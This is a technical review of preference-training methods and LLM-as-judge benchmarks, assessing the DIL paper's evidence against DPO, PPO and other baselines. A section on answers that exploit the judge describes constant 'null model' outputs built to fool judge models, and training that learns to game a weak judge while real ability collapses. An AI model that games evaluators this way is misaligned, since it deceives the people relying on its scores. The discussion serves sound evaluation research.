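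| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | none |
| Usual judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Verdict | probability that the model's answer is better | five-point scale, with each pair shown in both orders | mark from 1 to 10 |

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that AlpacaEval 2 calculates win rates by averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting wins. If the judge gives the model's answer a 90 percent chance of being better on one prompt and a 60 percent chance on another, the win rate is 75 percent, even though the judge favours the model's answer on both prompts.

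*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a benchmark drawn from 200,000 requests to Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 Turbo scored the requests on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and the researchers took two high-scoring requests from each of 250 topics. The judge model writes its own answer before it grades a pair of answers. Testing one model takes 1,000 judgements and costs about $20. All the requests are in English, and none has a follow-up question.

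MT-Bench is much worse than Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 at telling similar models apart. Li, Chiang and colleagues tested the benchmarks on 20 well-known models and counted the pairs whose 95 percent confidence intervals didn't overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87 percent of the pairs, AlpacaEval 2 separated 83 percent, and MT-Bench separated 23 percent. MT-Bench still ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena's voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it is little help in judging a small gap, such as the 0.17 points by which inverse reinforcement learning led SPIN after one round.

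Benchmarks can also rank the same methods differently. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares many preference methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, α-DPO scores 40.2 percent, slightly ahead of DPO's 39.0, but on Arena-Hard it scores 24.6 percent against DPO's 32.4. All four scores are corrected for length and come from the same judge model.

These benchmarks are old, but new papers still report them. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlpacaEval 2 and version 0.1 of Arena-Hard, and Jang and colleagues also compare their models with the 2023 versions of GPT-4. The best eight-billion-parameter models in Jang and colleagues' table score just over 50 percent on AlpacaEval 2, which, taken literally, would make them as good as GPT-4 Turbo. More likely, the prompts are too easy to show the difference, or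 preference training has taught small models to write the kind of answer this judge picks.

The DIL paper reports no results on any of the three benchmarks. This is surprising for its Mistral and Llama models, because Xiao and colleagues took most of their training settings from the SimPO paper, and models trained that way are usually tested on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

### Length control

Judge models tend to favour long answers. Dubois and colleagues measured this preference by adding one sentence to GPT-4 Turbo's prompts. Asking for as much detail as possible raised its AlpacaEval win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50 to 64.3 percent, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9 percent. Part of the effect may be justified, since a short answer can leave out something useful, but these changes in win rate are larger than those most new training methods produce.

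Their remedy is to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win on prompt }x)=\sigma\!\left(a+b\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right)+c\,d_x\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's general advantage over its opponent, $\Delta_x$ is how much longer its answer is, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The last term accounts for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the opponent, with $d_x$ as the difficulty. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the fitted probabilities over all prompts, with the length term set to zero.

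Suppose a model has no general advantage, the prompt is of average difficulty ($d_x=0$), and $b$ has an invented value of 0.8. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than its opponent's, the regression predicts a 65 percent chance of winning. At two standard deviations, the chance rises only to 68 percent because the tanh function flattens out. Without the length term, it is 50 percent.

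On the real leaderboard, a Mistral model trained with DPO had a raw win rate of 34.9 percent, compared with 15.8 percent for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but the Mistral model's answers were more than twice as long. After the correction, the Mistral model scored 30.0 percent and GPT-4 scored 30.2 percent. The correction also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the p-value for that improvement was 0.07 in Dubois and colleagues' own test.

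Length control can also change which method scores higher. Jang and colleagues' own method, IRPO, has a raw win rate of 45.3 percent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, well above SimPO's 38.6. With length control, IRPO falls to 40.0 and SimPO rises to 43.5. DIL's published win rates are all raw.

The correction reduces the effect of length but does not remove it. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, Claude 2.1's corrected score still ranged from 18.2 percent with concise answers to 30.3 percent with detailed ones. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a Llama model whose corrected score varied between 23 and 29 percent depending on the requested length.

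The correction is likely to have some error, for two reasons. The regression estimates $b$ from prompts on which a model's answer is unusually long or short, so if a model is wordy on every prompt, little evidence separates its wordiness from its quality. And if longer answers are better because they contain more, the correction removes some of the credit they deserve.

A dishonest developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were clearly better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9 percent because the regression attributed the losses to length. They then added a penalty on large values of $b$, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2 percent.

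### Formatting and order

Li, Chiang and colleagues extend the same idea to formatting with style control, which adds an answer's use of headings, bold type and lists to the regression alongside its length. Asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for more detail raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with style control.

The correction may penalize formatting too heavily. Asking for more formatting raised the uncorrected score by only 0.4 points but lowered the corrected score by 6.8. If a paper reports both scores, readers can see how much the result depends on the correction.

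Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that GPT-4 judges also often favour whichever answer comes first. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. A model whose answers always came first would then score 60 percent without being better than its opponent, and DIL scored about that against the chosen summaries. Such a bias would matter less for the ranking of methods, because every method in the table would benefit.

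Random ordering evens out the bias on average but adds some noise. Showing each pair in both orders works better because it also identifies the pairs where the verdict changes with the order, and researchers can count those as ties. AlpacaEval uses random ordering and Arena-Hard uses both orders. Xiao and colleagues probably randomised the order too, since they followed Rafailov and colleagues, who did.

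### Answers that exploit the judge

Zheng and colleagues set out to find how badly a judge can fail. They built "null models", which give the same answer to every prompt whatever it asks. Constant answers that simply praised themselves won less than 1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. But constant answers designed to confuse the judge scored as well as the best real models or better:

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
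|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer | 86.5 | 83.0 | 9.55 |
| Best verified model before October 2024 | 57.5 | 82.6 | 8.96 |

Length control made this worse. The constant answer was short, so the correction raised its AlpacaEval score from 76.9 to 86.5 percent.

Nothing suggests that researchers who publish alignment methods cheat like this. Publishing the answers along with the scores is a good defence, because anybody who read a few answers would notice the cheating. A subtler problem is that if the judge's verdicts also guide training, the model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses without anybody intending it.

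In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used online DPO to train small models on Anthropic-HH prompts, with an automatic judge choosing the preferred answers, and then measured win rates against the SFT model. When the judge was DeBERTa, a weak scoring model, the win rate often exceeded 90 percent while average accuracy on seven standard tests fell by more than ten points. With Skywork, a stronger judge, one model's win rates stayed between about 50 and 60 percent.

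With randomly picked pairs and DeBERTa as judge, Gemma-2B lost 12 points of accuracy on average, but the standard deviation was 14, so some runs collapsed and others hardly changed. A win rate alone would have hidden the collapse. Fixed-answer tests on the same model would reveal it, but the DIL paper has none for Pythia.

### Judges related to the source of the training data

A judge may also favour a model because that model learned from the judge or from a closely related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) name and measure this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each model's answers and compared the copies in pairs, using the same three models as judges.

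The preference leakage score measures how much a student benefits from having its own teacher as judge. Each student in a pair has one win rate when its own teacher judges and another when the other student's teacher judges. The score is the percentage by which the first exceeds the mean of the two, averaged over both students. If each student wins 60 percent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 percent when the other teacher does, the mean is 50 percent and the score is 20 percent.

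| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Most of these effects are larger than the gaps between the alignment methods that these benchmarks rank. The low scores in the last row don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are fair judges, because the score depends on the difference between two judges' verdicts and can't detect a bias they share.

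Li, Sun and colleagues also found that the bias grows with the share of the training data that comes from a model related to the judge, and that it is strongest for the smallest students and on subjective questions. Most academic papers on alignment use small students. The result may also help explain the jump in AlpacaEval scores that Zhang and colleagues got from GPT-4's answers.

The link between judge and training data is looser for preference training on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated answers from many models, than in this experiment, where the students copied the judge's own writing. Still, AlpacaEval 2's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, belongs to the same family as the model that gave the ratings. Methods trained on the same ratings all stand to gain from this, but one that follows the ratings more closely could gain more. This is less of a concern for DIL's own win rates, because people supplied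 the labels for TL;DR and Anthropic-HH.

Using a judge from an unrelated model family can reduce favoritism towards related models, but that judge may be less accurate. Li, Chiang and colleagues ranked the same 20 models on Arena-Hard with several judges and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo, 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama-3-70B. Combining two good judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini, helped a little, raising the correlation to 0.97 and reducing the preference for OpenAI's models.

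Dubois and colleagues found that judges' preference for their own answers changed models' scores but not their ranking. They had three judges compare the same models with GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large scored 28.2 percent with Claude 3 Opus as the judge and 45.5 percent when it judged itself. But all three judges put the five models in the same order, and Mistral Large still ranked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus above itself. The ranking may be less reliable in comparisons of training methods, where the differences are usually much smaller than they were between these models.

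### When the judge changes

A win rate is specific to one version of a judge. The judge in the DIL paper is a date-stamped version of a commercial model, and once OpenAI retires that version, nobody outside the company can repeat the comparisons exactly. If researchers publish the answers and the individual verdicts, others can give the old answers and their own new ones to a current judge. Researchers can also use an open-weight judge, which anybody can keep a copy of, although the low correlation for Llama-3-70B suggests that such a judge can be less accurate.

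A new win rate can't safely be compared with an older one from another paper, even when the set-ups look alike. Xiao et al. and Kim et al. both trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic-HH and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with the dataset's chosen answers. DPO won 59 percent of the time in one paper and 48.5 percent in the other. That 10.5-point gap is nearly twice DIL's lead over DPO. Differences in the judge's version, the training settings or the way the models sampled their answers could explain it.

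### Agreement between judges and people

The usual defence of judge models comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which compared their judgments with those of 58 experts and thousands of Chatbot Arena users. Strong models agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

When a judge model agrees with people on 80 percent of comparisons, the reliability of its win rates depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50 percent, so a model that people prefer 60 percent of the time would score only 56 percent. If the mistakes all favour one side, such as the longer answer, a model can appear to lead even when people have no overall preference. With 80 percent agreement and a reported win rate of 65 percent, people could prefer the model in anywhere from 45 to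 85 percent of comparisons.

Agreement is also lower when the judge has to work out which answer is right. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs of answers in which only one is objectively correct. GPT-4o, with Arena-Hard's instructions, scored between 51 and 75 percent depending on the category, while guessing would score 50. A judge that predicts fairly well which of two conversational replies people would prefer can therefore still be poor at identifying which of two proofs is valid.

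Replacing the judge with people would not solve this. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues examined small open models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the copies' answers, but targeted tests of ability found little improvement. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) reviews this work and notes that the copies still lagged in factual accuracy and problem solving. They had picked up ChatGPT's style much more easily than its knowledge, and the raters could not easily tell the two apart. A judge model that agreed perfectly with those raters would also have overrated the copies.

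## Checking whether the RLHF baseline contains reinforcement learning

Test scores and win rates rank only the methods that researchers chose to train. For their Mistral and Llama models, Xiao and colleagues compared DIL with SFT, DPO, IPO, SLiC, KTO, CPO, SimPO and f-DPO, which replaces DPO's reverse KL penalty with other divergences. Their Pythia experiments leave out KTO and use SFT only as an opponent. All of these baselines are offline methods, so the tables can't show that imitation beats RLHF in the classical sense, however large DIL's lead is.

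Xiao and colleagues argue that DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF by a simpler route, and they describe RLHF's reinforcement learning as inefficient and unstable. In their plans for future work, they acknowledge that their analysis covers only offline training and that a version of DIL with on-policy learning would be worth exploring. If "existing methods" in their abstract means existing offline methods, the comparison is reasonable.

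A citation in their introduction makes this answer harder to accept. They write that DPO and its variants align models suboptimally with preference data, and they cite two studies for this. One of them, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), has as its main finding that PPO beats DPO. If that finding holds, a method can beat DPO and still do worse than RLHF.

### Whether DPO can stand in for PPO

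*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that two-stage RLHF and DPO produce the same model under strict conditions. The reward model and the language model must be able to express the same rewards, the language model must be able to reach the best solutions, and training must find them exactly.

Xu and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion. They prove that every model PPO could produce also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other minima that PPO would never produce. Their counterexample has one prompt, three possible answers, and a single preference pair in which answer 1 beat answer 2:

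| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A model that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The model PPO produces | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss depends only on answers 1 and 2, and it reaches its minimum as soon as answer 2 has zero probability. A model that gives answer 3 nine times out of ten therefore still has the minimum loss, as long as it never gives answer 2. PPO can't produce such a model because the KL penalty becomes infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives.

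The example depends on that exact zero, though, and a real language model gives every response some probability. Suppose the reference model gives answer 3 a probability of 10 percent and answers 1 and 2 45 percent each. A reward model trained on the single pair has no data on answer 3 and might score it slightly too high. With $\beta=0.1$, if it scores answer 3 just 0.37 above answer 1, equivalent to predicting that people would prefer it 59 percent of the time, PPO at its optimum will give answer 3 nine times as often as answer 1. PPO can therefore go wrong in the same way as DPO. Which method does so more often depends on how each treats responses that the preference data don't cover, and we can't determine that by proof.

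A bad minimum matters only if training leads to it. If each answer had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise the score of answer 1, lower that of answer 2 and leave answer 3 alone, so answer 3 would become less likely. But neural networks share parameters between answers, so lowering one answer's score can raise another's. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response was missing from the preference data. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting those errors, and PPO learned the right answers.

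### PPO against DPO in experiments

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on full-sized models, using the Anthropic-HH conversations, SafeRLHF (a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety) and two collections of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. For iterative DPO, they labeled the new responses with a reward model or test cases.

| Task and base model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
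|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, Llama-2-7B | score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | safe answers, % | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | helpfulness, relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems, CodeLlama-34B | solved within five attempts, % | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
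| CodeContest, CodeLlama-34B | solved with ten submissions, % | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" claims that PPO surpasses the other methods "in all cases", which is a little too strong. Iterative DPO has a slightly higher safety rate than PPO, and on APPS the seven-billion-parameter model did slightly worse after PPO than after SFT. The programming results are weak evidence about RLHF because the reward came from running the code against test cases, not from a model of human preferences. The DPO model that scored zero on CodeContest wrote many meaningless snippets, so that training run had collapsed.

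The Anthropic-HH result is the most relevant to DIL. When GPT-4 compared replies from the two models, PPO won 42 percent of the time, DPO won 30 percent, and the rest were ties. If a tie counts as half a win, PPO's win rate was 56 percent. The rough conversion in the previous section gives DIL the same win rate against DPO on this dataset. The base models and the judge's instructions differ, so this doesn't show that DIL and PPO are equally good. But PPO's advantage was large enough to cancel a lead over DPO like DIL's.

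In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also from 2024, Hamish Ivison and colleagues separately varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 percent in mathematics and up to 1.2 percent in general domains, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 percent. If PPO and an offline method learn from different data, the gap between their scores can therefore be due more to the data than to the methods.

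Both studies used older models, from the Llama 2 generation, and, as Li points out, they cover only two or three algorithms. In Li's own 2026 experiments, SGRPO, an online method, beat DPO by 8.9 points in one case.

A newer comparison with PPO comes from Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained three small chat models on versions of UltraFeedback, adjusting only a small set of added weights, and had GPT-5.4-mini mark the results on MT-Bench. The last column is the mean of the other three:

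| | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 | 6.17 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 | 6.18 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 | 6.18 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 | 6.18 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 | 6.13 |

PPO and DPO tie exactly on average, but they also tie with the models that had no preference training. The tie is weak evidence that PPO has lost its advantage, because scores that training hardly changed can't show which kind of training is better. The models had already been through their developers' own post-training, and MT-Bench is poor at separating similar models. Sinha and colleagues were also mainly interested in what each method does inside the network.

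### Why a reward model helps without adding information

PPO's advantage over DPO is odd because the reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from the same labels that DPO uses. Training a reward model on those labels can lose information but can't add any. Sampling new responses from the language model can't add any either, because no person judges them.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines this puzzle with experiments designed to isolate online sampling. The researchers trained Pythia models on TL;DR summaries and used DPO's loss throughout. For the online version they trained a reward model on the same preference pairs, starting from the same SFT model. They then sampled 25 summaries for each prompt, had the reward model rank them, and ran DPO with the best and the worst as the new pair. The learning rate, the batch size and the number of training steps stayed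 the same. GPT-4o compared the results with summaries written by people, on 600 test posts, and the win rates are averages over three seeds:

| | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO, one pass over the pairs | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The second column uses the same model size and dataset as one experiment in the DIL paper. In that column, online sampling added 5.9 points to DPO. In the DIL paper, DIL scored 2.7 points higher than DPO against the chosen summaries. The judges and the opposing summaries differ, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, online sampling improved DPO by more than DIL's reported lead, without changing the DPO loss, and Xiao and colleagues had no baseline that used online sampling.

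*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* considers six explanations for the gap. One is that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, but their labels come from a reward model trained only on the old pairs. Another is that offline methods fail to keep the model near its reference, which follows from the theorem on data coverage that Raheja and Pochhi cite. The researchers accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap, because both versions of DPO had the same built-in tie to the reference model, and earlier attempts to add an explicit KL penalty to offline DPO narrowed the gap without closing it.

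The researchers tested two more explanations. The first was that extra samples made the optimisation easier, in which case adding more should help further, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rates by only half a point or less. The second was that reward models were better at using varied data, in which case the gap should shrink on uniform data. To test this, the researchers built a dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. DPO reached a win rate of 56.8 percent on it, and a further round of online DPO raised that to 65.2 percent.

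Reward models seem to generalise better than models trained with DPO. On preference pairs kept out of training, a separate 1.4-billion-parameter reward model had an average likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for the implicit reward that DPO learns. The separate model was also better at choosing the best of many sampled summaries. It is still unclear why it generalises better, since both start from the same network and learn from the same pairs.

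The explanation that was not ruled out is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A separate reward model scores the finished text. DPO has to express the same preference as a probability for each token, and the first token's probability must account for how every possible continuation would turn out. That is harder to learn from the same number of labels. Two-stage training learns the simpler reward model first, and reinforcement learning then searches only among language models that are optimal for some simple reward.

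Two results support this account. Reward models with 1.4 billion parameters chose among the 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly as well as 6.9-billion-parameter reward models did, so judging summaries seems to need a smaller network than writing them. If the account is right, online training should also stop helping where judging is no easier than writing, and the researchers tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9 to 23.2 percent. In the other test, the reward was a ROUGE score against a reference summary that the model can't see. A perfect judge would have to know the reference, and could then copy it out. Online DPO scored 0.352 on this test and offline DPO scored 0.354.

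These tests all use one task and one family of small models. The two-word task changed the source of the labels as well as the length of the summaries. The online method was DPO with a single batch of fresh samples, so the results don't cover PPO's strengths and weaknesses. Still, the tests establish fairly well that sampling plus a reward model can beat offline training when the loss, the labels and the starting model are the same.

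Xiao and colleagues and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describe RLHF's two stages in almost the same way. Xiao and colleagues merge the stages in DIL because they consider them complex and unstable, but *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* attributes RLHF's advantage to keeping them separate. If that explanation is right, it weakens the motivation for DIL.

### When offline training keeps up

Offline methods should come close to online ones if the responses are very short or the reward is as hard to learn as the task itself, as in the two tests above. They should also come close if the preference pairs cover everything the model is likely to write.

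The easiest way to improve coverage is to take the pairs from the model to be trained. On the dataset of the SFT model's own summaries, one round of online DPO from the SFT model reached 58.8 percent, only 2 points above offline DPO. On the original pairs, which came from various models, the gap was 6.4 points. The researchers expected the smaller gap, because the online round in effect relabels similar samples with a less reliable judge. The 65.2 percent came from another round that started from the DPO model, and DPO had no second pass over this dataset for comparison.

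Xu and colleagues saw the same thing on SafeRLHF. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, only 55.4 percent of its answers were safe. First fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the dataset raised that to 71.8 percent, and removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8 percent. Iterative DPO, which labels the model's own responses, passed 99 percent by its second round. DPO remained less helpful than PPO throughout, but the safety gap between them varied widely depending on how DPO's data were prepared.

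Few of these conditions hold in the DIL experiments. UltraFeedback's answers come from many other models and are much longer than two words. Xiao and colleagues did fine-tune Pythia on the chosen responses first, which should reduce the mismatch. On this evidence, an online baseline would probably have scored higher than DPO did in their tables, at least when a judge compares responses. Its GSM8K result is harder to guess, because DPO's losses there have other possible causes.

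### What a fair PPO baseline needs

A comparison that includes PPO can still be unfair, because PPO has more parts than DPO and each can be set badly. In tests by Xu and colleagues on the introductory APPS problems, the first version of PPO solved 18.0 percent, 20 points less than the SFT model. A researcher who stopped there could have reported that plain SFT beats reinforcement learning. Normalising the advantages (rescaling the estimates of how much better each response did than expected) raised the score to 38.1 percent. A larger batch then raised it to 42.3, and letting the reference model slowly follow the model being trained raised it to 44.4.

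On Anthropic-HH, the same changes moved PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even the first version was ahead of DPO. A PPO set-up that works for conversation can therefore fail on harder tasks. Most of the choices can also be tilted either way:

| Choice | Favours PPO | Favours the offline method |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | the offline method starts from a model that has never seen similar responses | only the offline method gets extra SFT on the chosen responses |
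| Preference data | the reward model learns from additional labels | the offline method gets fresh pairs and the reward model gets old ones |
| Reward model | a model related to the final judge | a small or badly fitted model |
| KL penalty | many values tried for PPO, one for the offline method | one value copied from another paper |
| Compute | no count of the cost of sampling | PPO has to stop while it is still improving |

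PPO and the offline method should start from the same SFT model, and the reward model should learn from exactly the pairs that the offline method uses. The Self-Rewarding PPO experiments use a public reward model, which is convenient but brings in labels that the offline method never had. Researchers can report PPO's performance with the best available reward model as a separate result.

A sensible default is to make the reward model the same size as the language model. A smaller one was enough for short summaries, but that may not hold for mathematics or long answers. Researchers should also report how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher in held-out pairs. If it does little better than chance, we can't conclude anything about reinforcement learning from PPO's failure. A different model should judge the final responses, since PPO trains the language model to score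 well on the reward model. Xu and colleagues kept their evaluation models out of training for this reason.

The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, needs to be tuned properly because it determines how far PPO can exploit errors in the reward. In the three-answer example, an error of 0.37 made the wrong answer nine times as likely as the right one at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=1$, it would be only a third as likely. Raheja and Pochhi describe the usual pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising as the model moves away from the reference, while the true quality peaks and then falls. So researchers should choose $\beta$ using a separate judge on prompts reserved for tuning, and report how far each final model has moved from the reference. They should give PPO as many tuning trials as the methods it is compared with. If PPO's reference model is allowed to move, they should report that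 too, because it weakens the constraint to stay close to the SFT model, whereas ordinary DPO keeps its reference fixed.

Compute is harder to equalise. The online runs in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* took the same number of training steps as the offline ones, but they also needed a reward model and about 2.3 million sampled summaries. A paper can either report each method's best result with the GPU-hours it used, or give the offline method the same number of GPU-hours for more passes or a wider search. Both are fair if the paper says which it did. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a second pass raised DPO's score by 2.5 points, so extra training could account for some of an online method's lead, though not all of it here.

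Limited hardware is a good reason to use offline methods. PPO has to hold several models in memory, and Xiao and colleagues worked with four A100 GPUs. But a group without the hardware for PPO can still test online training by sampling once from the SFT model, ranking the samples with a reward model, and training again with its existing loss. No training run in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* took more than eight hours.

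The most informative experiment for DIL would train five models from the same starting point: DPO and DIL on the original pairs, DPO and DIL on fresh pairs ranked by the same reward model, and a tuned PPO model. If DIL beat DPO with both kinds of pairs, the gain would be due to its loss. If the lead disappeared with fresh pairs, DIL would mainly be a way to compensate for old data, which would still be useful to anyone who can't sample new responses. Only the comparison with PPO could show whether DIL beats RLHF.

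## Matching the training recipe: tuning, length normalisation and controlled re-runs

DIL's published comparisons are all with offline methods, so the remaining question is whether its loss works better than theirs. A higher score supports that only if nothing else changed along with the loss. In practice, a new method usually has its own learning rate, strength setting and small implementation choices, and any of these can change a score by more than the loss does.

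### What has to be equal

| What should match | In the DIL experiments |
|---|---|
| Starting model | the same SFT model for every method |
| Data and length of training | the same pairs, one epoch, batches of 128 |
| Learning-rate search | the same four rates for every method |
| Search budget | up to 64 settings for a baseline, 4 for DIL |
| Length normalisation | DIL and SimPO divide by length, standard DPO doesn't |
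| Choice of the final model | not stated |

The starting model is the first thing to match because it can affect results more than the loss does. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with ORPO, which is designed to combine SFT and preference training in a single stage, and it scored 14.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2. When they ran SFT first and then used only the preference part of ORPO's loss, it scored 24.1 percent, slightly above DPO's 23.4. Someone who had compared only single-stage ORPO with DPO would have wrongly attributed the gap to the loss instead of the training recipe.

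Keeping the SFT term in the second stage lowered ORPO's score to 13.4 percent. The same kind of term seemed to preserve arithmetic performance in SLiC and CPO, so it may help on GSM8K but hurt on benchmarks where a judge compares answers.

Xiao and colleagues tuned the baselines more extensively than DIL. They tried three values of $\beta$ for DPO, f-DPO, KTO and CPO, four settings for IPO, 12 for SimPO and 16 for SLiC. With four learning rates, that makes between 12 and 64 runs per baseline if they tried every combination. DIL's loss has no settings to tune, so it had four runs, one per learning rate. The main table also uses DIL's default LSIF variant, even though the UKL and BCE variants both beat it on Llama on all four tests for which they report variants. On MuSR, for example, BCE scored 47.35 percent and LSIF scored 42.75.

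A search also has to cover the right range. Xiao and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO on the same kind of UltraFeedback pairs, the best $\beta$ was lower than all of these, at 0.003 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.005 on Mistral-7B. The best learning rates were at opposite ends of the range, $10^{-6}$ for Llama and $3\times10^{-7}$ for Mistral, so a rate tuned on one model may not suit another.

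A smaller $\beta$ would not necessarily have improved DPO's results in the DIL paper's main table. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned for the best AlpacaEval score, whereas the DIL paper's six tests have fixed answers. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen models on pairs of mathematical solutions, DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.05 for the 14-billion one, both within the range that Xiao and colleagues searched. The best $\beta$ seems to depend on the data and the goal, and a smaller one, which lets the model drift further from the reference model, could even have made DPO's arithmetic worse.

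Xiao and colleagues write that they tuned each baseline thoroughly and reported its best performance, but they don't say what they used to judge which was best. They list the values they searched but not the ones they selected. If they chose settings using the six tests, every score is the highest of several noisy results, and the methods with the most settings gained the most from luck. That would have favoured SLiC and SimPO over DIL. Choosing settings on separate prompts avoids this problem. Li's comparison has a different version of it, since his main table uses a checkpoint from the first of three epochs for two of the online methods.

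### What length normalisation does to DIL

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so longer responses have more negative totals, and training can change those totals by more. Length normalisation replaces the sum with the average per token. SimPO's loss uses this average. Xiao and colleagues say in an appendix that they also normalise the likelihoods in DIL to avoid length bias, although their loss formula doesn't show it.

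If a response has $n$ tokens, and if they average the reference model's log-probabilities in the same way (they only mention the model in training), the loss becomes

$$-\,\rho_\theta(y_w)^{1/n_w}+\tfrac12\,\rho_\theta(y_l)^{2/n_l}$$

Length normalisation makes LSIF much more stable. In the earlier example, a 2 percent rise per token multiplied a long response's ratio by 380. The same rise multiplies the normalised ratio by only 1.02, so a few long responses can no longer dominate a training step.

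With length normalisation, the loss no longer matches its derivation, because the normalised probabilities don't sum to one and so their ratio isn't a density ratio. Suppose a 300-token response is 1 percent more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Leaving aside the requirement that probabilities sum to one, the printed loss is lowest when the model makes this response 1 percent more likely than the reference model does, while the normalised loss is lowest when the model makes it about 20 times as likely, since $1.01^{300}\approx 20$. The target of DIL's printed loss lies between true imitation and DPO's target. With normalisation, DIL's target is far sharper than DPO's at $\beta=0.1$, though real training stops well short of either.

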